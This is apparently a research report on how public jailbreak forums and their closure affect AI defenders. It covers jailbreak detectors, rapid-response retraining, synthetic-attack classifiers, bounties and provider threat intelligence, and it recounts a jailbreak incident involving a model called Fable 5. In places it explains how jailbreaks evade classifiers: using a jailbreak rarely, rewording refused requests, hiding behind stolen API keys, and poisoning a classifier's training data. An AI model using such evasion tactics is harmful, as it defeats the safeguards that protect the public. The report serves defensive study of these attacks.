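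This result is mixed evidence on whether closing forums would hurt defenders. Piet and colleagues built the dataset from publicly shared jailbreaks, and the detector needed a month of labelled jailbreaks to start. After that it needed only traffic, which a provider has even if nobody posts jailbreaks publicly. A provider that already has a good detector could presumably keep it current for some time after the forums closed.

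The self-trained detector depended heavily on its first month of human labels, because errors in its early labelling carry over into later training. When the researchers supplied human labels for only one week, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for a detector retrained on human labels. When it retrained monthly instead of weekly, it missed 4.4%, barely better than the 4.5% missed by a detector that never retrained.

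Real traffic would also be harder to learn from than this dataset, because jailbreaks are likely to be much rarer in it. About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, but when Piet and colleagues cleaned the WildChat prompts, they found 54 hidden jailbreaks, or about 0.3% of the total. A detector that falsely flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would produce about 20 false alarms alongside 3,900 real attacks in the dataset. In traffic like WildChat's, roughly a quarter of the prompts it flagged would be harmless, and it would then train on those errors. Self-training might still work in such traffic, but the published result does not cover that case.

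Providers may also be reluctant to train on the customer conversations they have. Anthropic collected the harmless training examples for its first classifiers of this kind from outside contractors and none from its customers.

Self-training works only while new attacks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on prompts from two automated attack programs absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% from one program and 10% from the other. A detector trained on what people post therefore seems weak against attacks of a different kind.

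To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a prompt does rather than how it looks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system removes the request from the prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and sends the results to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt probably contains a universal jailbreak. This method needs no labelled examples, and it caught 79% and 51% of the same unfamiliar attacks. It did worse than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of those that produced harmful answers, while the detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. The researchers suggest using the system to alert human analysts, who could add what it finds to the detector's training data.

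Apart from the tests on the two automated programs, the jailbreaks in these results were written by hand, and every attack fitted in a single message. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to get around it, which makes the miss rates look more reassuring than they are. A detector that misses 5.5% of attacks on average stops most people who paste in a random jailbreak. But someone who tries 20 different ones will probably find one that works, and can then share it on a forum for everyone else to use.

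### How far one example goes

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defender could block a new kind of attack after seeing only a handful of successful examples. The researchers used six attack strategies from the research literature against three models, each guarded by a classifier that screened users' prompts. For each strategy, a language model made 1,000 attempts to write new variants from the examples. The researchers then compared five ways of using the variants, from simple text-matching rules to retraining the classifier.

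Retraining worked best. After the defender had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%, and that of unseen modified versions fell by 93.6%. Text-matching rules also did well on the original attacks but considerably worse on the modified ones, as expected of a method that looks for particular wording.

Much of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the single examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. False alarms rose only slightly, partly because the researchers adjusted the classifier to refuse about as many harmless prompts as before.

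If this holds for forum jailbreaks, defenders need far fewer than forums supply. One or two early examples from each of the 131 families that Shen and colleagues identified might give a defender most of the benefit of the whole collection. Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples before they begin, but they can write some of those themselves once they understand the technique. The harm to defenders from closing a forum would then depend on how much longer it takes them to see the first example of each new family.

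The modified attacks in this test were close relatives of attacks the defender had already seen, such as the same trick with a different encoding. The 93.6% drop is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would handle a wholly new idea, for which the 10% to 14% that Piet and colleagues' detector caught is probably a better guide. The experiment also assumed that someone would notice each successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach depends on finding a jailbreak before malicious people have used it much. They add that it works better if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious people. An open hobbyist forum fits that description quite well, because members who jailbreak a chatbot for fun unintentionally warn the provider about methods that criminals may also be using.

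Blocking a jailbreak quickly helps less when a single answer can do great damage. Blocking it after a day is a good result if people were using it to write erotic stories, but that is too late if the first user asked for help with a weapon and got it.

Rapid response is now part of the safeguards Anthropic applies to its more capable models, and OpenAI has proposed a similar system, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Huang and colleagues also showed that attackers who corrupt 1% of the training data can make such a classifier block harmless requests or miss real attacks. A provider that trained directly on forum posts would let strangers corrupt the data in this way, so the posts need checking first.

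Later work has tried to automate the decision of when to retrain. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains a filter on prompts that look unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues object that harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic would never trigger such a system. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks, taken together, have changed enough to call for an update. A similar alarm, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), went off in 17 of 20 tests on real jailbreak text, though the researchers chose when to introduce the change. Such alarms could partly replace a forum as an early warning, but they show only that something has changed. An analyst still has to work out what the new attack is, which a forum post often explains.

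### Training on invented attacks

Defenders can also try to have a model invent attacks instead of relying on real ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. A list about chemical weapons, for example, prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits school chemistry. A model trained without safety limits wrote thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translated and reworded them or wrapped them in known jailbreaks. The researchers then trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the model produced them.

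Anthropic tested a prototype defence by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

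A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, including on kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training data. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam and 26% of those in a much harder one, so working chemists would have noticed the false alarms far more than most users.

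Cunningham and colleagues trained the next generation of filters on synthetic data too. The first stage of the final system checks signals from inside the guarded model as it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. The whole system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the older filters needed. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

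Real attackers still contributed a lot to this progress. Further testing of the older filters had found two classes of attack that hid harmful material from classifiers that checked only the prompt or only the answer, so the researchers had one classifier read both together. Serious weaknesses fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although the second figure rests on only two cases. They trained the new classifier the same way as the old one, so the improvement came from the change in design. A few new kinds of attack had revealed a flaw that thousands more examples of familiar attacks might never have exposed.

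### What real examples still add

"Synthetic" attacks usually build on techniques that people devised. Sharma and colleagues gave their attack-writing model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 synthetic examples, contains attacks that combine tactics from real chats. According to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), the software used to build it found about 5,700 groups of such tactics. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter against a program that continually generates new attacks. The filter caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine tests and let nearly all harmless ones through. The attack program also takes ideas from public platforms, tests them, and combines and alters the ones that work.

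New ideas are more useful to these systems than more examples of old ones, because the systems can produce thousands of variations on a single idea. If every public forum closed, they could keep recombining the techniques they already had, but nobody knows how long that would keep pace with human attackers. Some of their ideas also come from sources other than forums. Research papers describe many techniques in detail, and the tactics in WildJailbreak came from conversations with chatbots.

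Real attacks are also useful for testing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may end up with a filter that does well on those tests and badly elsewhere. They tested some of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks had never been used in training, which suggests that other red-teamers' attacks had been. Forum posts could also provide test cases, especially for subjects on which nobody offers a bounty.

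Real examples are not always better for training. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks that had succeeded in red-teaming, but found that its resistance did not transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They also warn that poor-quality attacks can make a classifier worse. Piet and colleagues could use only about a third of the forum posts they examined, so raw forum data would need a lot of cleaning to be useful.

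No one appears to have trained the same classifier once on attacks that people found and once on an equal number of machine-generated attacks, then tested both versions on attacks that appeared later. That experiment would settle the question. The first-month detector in JailbreaksOverTime comes closest to showing what happens when the supply of new examples stops. It missed 5.5% of attacks by the end, but it was trained without synthetic data, and the attacks date from 2023.

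Shared jailbreaks probably improve defences more in some subjects than in others. Anthropic's classifiers guard a narrow area where a written list can separate the harmful from the harmless fairly well. Many requests on jailbreak forums are harder to sort. Code that breaks into a computer may be for a criminal or a security tester, and sexual fiction may break one company's rules but not another's. A model asked to invent attacks in these areas may not produce the requests people really make, so real examples should be more useful there.

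Shared jailbreaks are also more useful to people outside the large AI companies, who have no traffic of their own to learn from. Piet and colleagues compared a detector trained on their first month of data with PromptGuard, a free detector from Meta. At a false positive rate of 1%, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their dataset, while their detector missed 2.0% without any retraining. The comparison favours their detector because it was trained on the same kind of data. Still, a university group built it from a month of labelled prompts and a small open-weight model, and anyone could have copied the jailbreaks from the web.

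## What can defenders still see when sharing is hidden?

A provider sees every jailbreak attempt on its own service, whether the user found the method on Reddit, in a closed Telegram chat or on their own. Other defenders mostly see what people choose to share with them. When sharing moves to private channels, a university group may lose its only source of warnings, while a large provider still has others.

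### How a provider finds a jailbreak that nobody has reported

Defenders usually start with suspicious traffic. Classifiers block some exchanges as they happen, and slower monitoring reviews conversations afterwards. The model's answer can reveal a jailbreak even when the prompt looks harmless, because the attacker needs a usable one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company first learns of misuse: detection tools, enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Investigators then read the conversations, try to work out who is behind them, ban the accounts and pass what they learned to the people who build the classifiers.

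One flagged conversation may be a false alarm, so investigators look for others like it. Universal jailbreaks make these easier to find, because users paste in the same text again and again. Automated misuse is also repetitive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The operator's program always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Switching accounts does not hide this pattern, and Anthropic has built detectors for it in case the operator returns.

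Investigators can also link accounts to people using information from outside the platform. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some users reveal their employer or occupation to the chatbot. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location, but told Claude which institutions they worked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam worker in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

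Anthropic states how it found each of the nine influence operations in its September report, and it found none of them through a jailbreak forum. Automatic detection or the company's own investigations uncovered seven. Tips led it to the other two. One tip came from OpenAI, and the other came from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which had been following Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

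This offers a large provider only limited reassurance. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and no company can report the misuse it missed. These operations also relied mostly on ordinary writing and programming, which a model seldom refuses. When Claude did refuse, the users tended to reword the request, which people can learn to do without a forum: an operator in the Malaysian case negotiated milder language, and one in the Central African case relabelled a political loyalty score in neutral terms. Threat reports are therefore better evidence of how providers find harmful projects than of how they find new jailbreaks.

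### What a provider misses

Using a jailbreak rarely is the simplest way to keep it from being detected. If three people use it twice a month, their attempts don't form a cluster, and a classifier that missed it the first time will probably miss it again.

Attackers can also hide among legitimate customers by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One French-speaking hacktivist built a tool that found exposed keys and switched between them, so the requests blended in with the owners' own. The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys alone. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, mostly European political parties, media and related organisations, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed either case, so these durations don't show how long detection took.

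Investigators also need stored conversations to search. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change had real costs with customers but allowed it to research jailbreaks. Thirty days is short for that purpose. If a jailbreak is discovered two months after its last use, the conversations showing who used it, and for what, may be gone.

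A provider can't see what happens on another company's model. OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. Those reports also described hundreds of staff and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

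Even on its own service, a provider sees requests and answers but not always their consequences. OpenAI says its main evidence about several scams was what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. Anthropic likewise cannot see where an influence operation's text goes after it leaves Claude. To find out, it relies on outside researchers and other platforms, who are among those who lose most when forums close.

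### Bounties, contests and automated search

Providers can buy some of what they would otherwise read on forums. OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. Its April 2026 terms, set out in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from an empty chat without setting off moderation. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company turned the scheme into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since July 27 it has covered GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5.

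Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The April terms extended the agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A jailbreak sold this way helps OpenAI, but the finder can't warn another provider whose model has the same weakness, and academics can't study the jailbreak.

The reward is large for this market. It would pay for about 3,800 months of the cheapest plan at Kriminal, the jailbroken service described earlier, so a skilled person with a biology jailbreak would probably do better to sell it to OpenAI than to run a similar service. But the reward covers only biology, so it offers nothing to someone who has found a way to make fake nude pictures. It offers little to a hobbyist whose jailbreak works on one kind of question, although OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. It also excludes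 people who will not give their names.

Anthropic has run similar bounties. In one, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invited researchers to attack classifiers before their public release. Its May 2026 policy for its general security bounty put jailbreaks out of scope and asked people to report them by email instead. Since the summer, researchers have been able to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that concern hacking through a separate programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

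Public contests don't need the vetting. Anyone may attack a chosen model for a prize or a place in a ranking, and the organiser can publish the attacks once the developer has had time to respond. For academics, this makes a contest the closest substitute for a forum. But the organiser picks the models, the forbidden tasks and the dates, so the results show only what entrants tried against those models and tasks in a few weeks. Someone who earns a living from a jailbreak also has no reason to submit it.

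Automated search, such as the attack program in DARWIN, needs no volunteers, and anyone can run it on an open-weight model without asking permission or signing an agreement. On a commercial service, an outsider who sends thousands of attacks has to pay for them and may lose the account. A larger concern is that programs may not find the same jailbreaks people do. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on human jailbreaks caught few machine-made ones, which suggests that the two kinds differ so much that practicing against one is poor preparation for the other.

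Some security companies keep their own collections of jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that 11 jailbreaks the company 0DIN already knew worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. The corresponding numbers for two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were 130 and 91. 0DIN has an interest in showing that its collection is useful, and a raw count gives a jailbreak for rude jokes the same weight as one for malware. Still, if the figures are right, some known methods keep working after a change of model, so they last much longer than the "few days to a week" that crime-forum members complain about. It would help to know which of the 11 had already been reported to Anthropic.

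### What companies tell one another

A tip from another company can reveal misuse that a company has missed. OpenAI noticed that people it had dealt with before were active again and told Anthropic, which then found someone in Kenya using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 that were meant to look spontaneous. The companies did this without a public forum, but it depended on both of them looking for misuse and being willing to talk to a competitor.

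Companies mostly exchange signs of an operation, such as account names, web addresses and habits. These help catch a known group when it moves to another service. They are less useful against a jailbreak that strangers pass around, because the next user will have a different account and a different purpose. Sharing between companies also misses anyone who uses only open-weight models on their own hardware.

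The public gets a more general picture. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their owners' activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The telecoms company Verizon published some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. A security team can learn from them which stages of an attack now involve AI, but nobody could train a jailbreak detector on them.

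### The jailbreak of Fable 5

Governments have their own testers, and in June 2026 the US government restricted a leading model because of a jailbreak that had not depended on a forum. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defence against hackers. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, and none found a universal jailbreak.

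SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a June 9 post by Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, describing "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes also worked when the model was carrying out several malicious steps with software tools. The public could learn from the quoted remarks how long the work had taken and roughly what it achieved, but not the method. That is a useful middle course between a forum post and silence, though other developers could not have used the remarks to fix anything.

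The jailbreak that set off the government's action came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon called officials in Washington on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had called senior officials by the next morning.

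Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes, citing a national security threat but no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on both models, which required it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

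The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. The government said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the affair by fixing the problem or pausing access.

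Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. On June 12 it said that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. But at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

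Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sided with Anthropic. She had read the report, which Anthropic showed her, and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending their own software ask. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Fable had refused one wording of a request about insecure code and accepted another, and that Anthropic was not paying her. Ma (2026), in Fortune, also cited a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings and thought they were not aimed at attack. This was presumably Moussouris again, so the coverage has fewer independent sources than it appears to.

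Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon demonstrated. If a much weaker model can do the same thing, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But this does not fully answer the government, whose claim also covered what the method could make possible beyond the examples in one report. Anthropic also said that all reported jailbreaks of Fable were minor, which is hard to reconcile with Davies's description of malicious tool use, at least without knowing which tasks the British team chose. Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions, so most security researchers could not run the test themselves.

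The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The provider learned of this jailbreak through a business partner, and the government learned of it by telephone. A member of the crime forum ReHub had claimed to have broken Fable on June 10, but that claim has no known connection to these events. Well-connected people who find a jailbreak can evidently raise an alarm without a public forum. A hobbyist who found the same one could have sent an email, but would have had no way to get a cabinet department's attention.

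### Is a secret jailbreak a less serious one?

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the draft after Fable's return. It rates jailbreaks for hacking from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating is the sum of four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If the first score is zero, the rating is zero whatever the others are.

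The last score, discoverability, is directly relevant to forums. A technique gets the maximum if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted person has reported it in confidence. This makes sense for a provider deciding what to fix in the next few days, since thousands of people can copy a public jailbreak at once.

The score is an incomplete guide to whether sharing should be public, because it counts the attackers who learn from a post but not the defenders. It also works poorly for private criminal use. If a jailbreak circulates in a closed group of thirty fraudsters, its members can get it easily but nobody else can, and the provider can't score it until somebody notices it. If companies come to treat low discoverability as a sign of safety, they may worry least about the jailbreaks they take longest to find.

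### Who loses most

Large providers lose the least when sharing is hidden, because they can still see their own traffic and hear from people they pay to attack their models, government testers and competitors. They mainly lose early notice of new jailbreaks.

A small company that sells filters is worse off, though it still learns something from customers' complaints and its own red team. Makers of open-weight models may see attempts on a version they host, but public posts are one of the few ways they can learn how users get around the safety training in copies on other people's computers. That knowledge could still help them improve the next model.

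How much regulators can see depends on their standing with AI companies. The US government can test leading models before release, and Anthropic promised in June to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks and to send it threat reports before publication. An agency in a smaller country, with no testers and no AI provider based there, may learn about jailbreaks only from the news.

Reporters and academics probably lose the most. WIRED's reporters found the bikini pictures because users had posted their requests on Reddit. If those users had traded in a closed chat, reporters might not have found out and asked Reddit or OpenAI about it. Academics would have no new forum archives to study. Both groups also check companies' claims about their own safeguards, which nobody inside the industry is well placed to do.

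Providers could replace part of this loss by opening their records of jailbreaks to outside researchers. The most useful record would include the text of the jailbreak, the models it worked on, the date of its first known use and the date the provider blocked it. The risk to customers' privacy lies mainly in the request and the answer. Software can already separate a jailbreak from the request with few mistakes, and staff could check the remainder. Providers would have to keep confirmed jailbreaks for longer than the conversations around them, and bounty contracts would need an end date for secrecy.

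In June, Anthropic committed to giving government early access and prompt warnings, and its severity scale is a project for industry. Neither gives a university group anything to study. Access for academics would require someone to vet them, a promise not to ban their accounts for testing, and a delay before jailbreaks are released so that other providers could check their own models. A delay achieves little for open-weight models, so jailbreaks that work on those would have to stay with vetted readers, and a journalist or a student without an institution would still be shut out.

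## Where do users go when their community is banned?

PiunikaWeb reported a move to Discord after Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. How such displacement affects attackers and defenders depends on how many people move, how active they are afterwards, and whether outsiders can still see them. The evidence on all three comes from other banned communities, most of them devoted to hatred, harassment or conspiracy theories.

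How much users talk about moving to another site is a poor guide to how many move. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, studied Voat, a barely moderated imitation of Reddit that has since closed. In June 2015 Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, whose members mocked overweight people. Activity in the matching Voat community rose from 180 interactions in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after it, while the share that concerned moving between the sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Without similar counts for the jailbreakers' move to Discord, it is unclear whether that move was large or tiny.

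### r/The_Donald and r/Incels

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Members of r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, moved to thedonald.win after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Their moderators had set up the site as a backup the year before. r/Incels was for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner. After Reddit banned it in November 2017, members organised a move to incels.co on Discord.

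The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted a straight line to daily activity before the move and another to activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side, and measured the gap between the lines at the date of the move. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels. The number of people posting each day fell by 65% of its earlier average for The_Donald and by 116% for Incels. The Incels drop could exceed 100% only because the subreddit had been growing and was well above its average when Reddit closed it. Fewer newcomers joined either community after the move.

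These figures describe a sudden drop, after which posting recovered much faster than membership. Over the full 120 days, 2,270 users wrote about 411,000 posts on incels.co, compared with 18,088 users and 358,000 posts on r/Incels before the ban. For The_Donald, total posts fell by about 10% and the number of users fell by 52%. The totals include some days that the researchers left out of their model because of spam or missing data, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd probably raised posting on thedonald.win. Even so, the bans look much more effective when measured by users rather than posts.

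The average user was also far more active on the new sites. Users of thedonald.win averaged 73 posts, compared with 37 on the subreddit, and for Incels the average rose from 20 to 181. The higher averages seem to reflect which users moved, since those who could be tracked had already been unusually active on Reddit and typically posted less after the move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked users by matching identical usernames on Reddit and the new site, assuming that each pair belonged to one person. They matched 8,651 people for The_Donald and 286 for Incels, about 20% and 13% of the new sites' users. These people had averaged 127 and 320 posts on Reddit. After the move, a typical matched user posted about 43% less for The_Donald and 31% less for Incels, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 49%.

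The average rose because the casual members had dropped out, which is a selection effect. Suppose a forum has ten members who post 20 times a week and 90 who post once. That makes 290 posts a week, or 2.9 per member. The forum closes, and eight of the heavy posters and two of the light ones move to a new site. The eight cut back to 12 posts a week each, and the two still post once. The new site gets 98 posts a week from ten people, an average of 9.8. The average has more than tripled, even though nobody posts more than before and the total has fallen by two-thirds.

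The most active quarter of matched users cut their posting by about three quarters, while the least active quarter posted two to four times as much as before. The researchers take this as a sign that the move did not inflame a dedicated core. That may be right, but people who post most in any four months tend to post less in the next four, even without a ban. Users also had to post at least once after the move to count as matched, so someone who had posted only once on Reddit could not show a decline.

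The matched users' language also became harsher. For The_Donald, the share of their posts that software rated toxic rose by about 32%, and their use of hostile words rose by about 8%. For Incels, the toxic share did not change significantly, but the use of hostile words rose by about 10%. Jailbreak forum users might similarly turn to more dangerous requests once the platform's rules no longer apply, but nobody has looked for this.

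### Who follows a community, and who doesn't

Some communities stay together much better than others. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared r/FatPeopleHate with r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy community that Reddit banned in 2018. They counted 70,739 people who had posted in r/FatPeopleHate in the six months before its ban, and 24,569 who had posted in r/GreatAwakening in the six months before its own. They used the surge of new accounts on Voat and a set of matching usernames to estimate where these people went.

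| After the ban | r/FatPeopleHate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 29% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

Most people who moved posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but the most active 1% of the QAnon followers who had left Reddit altogether posted more. QAnon followers also rebuilt some of their old ties. Of the pairs who had commented on the same post on Reddit, 16.7% did so again on Voat, well above what chance would produce. Among r/FatPeopleHate users, 9.4% of such pairs did, no more than chance would produce.

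Monti and colleagues suggest that the QAnon followers on r/GreatAwakening had a body of shared knowledge to preserve, unlike the users of r/FatPeopleHate, who mocked strangers' photographs. By that reasoning, jailbreakers should stay together fairly well after a ban, since their forums exist to share knowledge. But few people build their identity around jailbreaking as QAnon followers did around their theory, and many jailbreak out of curiosity or for fun. The regulars may therefore behave more like r/GreatAwakening users, and everyone else more like r/FatPeopleHate users, though this is a guess based on two communities and one destination.

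Members of a banned subreddit can also keep using Reddit, unlike people who lose their accounts. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared people banned from Twitter with similar users on Gettr, a fringe network, and found that the groups differed mainly in how active they were there and how long they stayed. The banned users had become dependent on Gettr. Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak presumably felt less pressure to make a new venue work.

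Some may have moved to other subreddits. After Reddit banned r/Incels, an older subreddit, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too. Of the QAnon followers whom Monti and colleagues tracked on Reddit after the QAnon ban, 70% took part in r/The_Donald. But *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found a small rise in former members of r/Braincels and another banned men's community joining r/exredpill, a group for people leaving such movements. Jailbreakers who move to general chatbot subreddits stay visible to defenders but have to be more discreet about what they post.

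### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an independent forum whose members harass people, sometimes with false reports that send armed police to a victim's home. In August 2022, after someone did this to a Canadian trans activist, she began a campaign on Twitter to make technology companies drop the site. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traced the campaign's effects using 10.1 million forum posts, 525,000 Telegram messages and estimates of web traffic.

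Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic, withdrew on September 3. The forum stayed up at a Russian address, protected by a competitor, DDoS-Guard, which withdrew two days later. A third company, DiamWall, followed on September 15. By September 18 every address was down, including the one on the dark web, and there were no posts for about a week. The operator got the forum running again on September 27. In late October Zayo, one of the roughly 15 top-tier internet networks, blocked the forum, which stopped posts for another week before it returned.

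Members turned to the forum's Telegram channels as soon as the site became unreachable in late August. At times in October and November, the forum and Telegram together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Whenever the forum came back, members returned to it and the Telegram channels gradually went quiet. Activity on Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival, did not change significantly, but its users post anonymously, so a small influx could have gone unnoticed.

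At the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic were about half their previous levels. Vu and colleagues add that the forum recovered quickly from later attacks and at some point returned to its activity "before the interruption", though it is unclear whether they mean the level before September 2022. In mid-2023, it moved mainly to the dark web.

The casual members again dropped out first. Vu and colleagues defined the core as the 9% of members who had written about 80% of the posts. After Cloudflare withdrew, 49% of the core posted again, compared with 13% of everyone else. The 13% figure exaggerates the effect of the disruption because it covers everyone who had posted since 2013, many of whom had surely lost interest years earlier. Core members who stayed wrote about three posts a day, down from 3.5. The publicity also attracted people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold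 when Cloudflare withdrew, and 1,488 apparent newcomers had posted by the end of the year.

Kiwi Farms could return because its operator controlled the software and could restore the content from backups. Reddit controls a subreddit's archive, so the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak had no old forum to return to. Kiwi Farms users' brief stay on Telegram is therefore a poor guide to how long displaced jailbreakers will remain on Discord, and some may stay there permanently.

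### Bans after which activity rose

Displacement can also leave total activity as high as before. Parler, a social network that many Trump supporters used, went offline for about six weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels covering 112,705 people and found that overall activity on fringe networks rose during the outage, as Gab and Rumble gained users. Both were already running, so nobody had to build a new site or persuade others to try it. Similarly, Discord already had servers about jailbreaking that jailbreakers could use in 2025.

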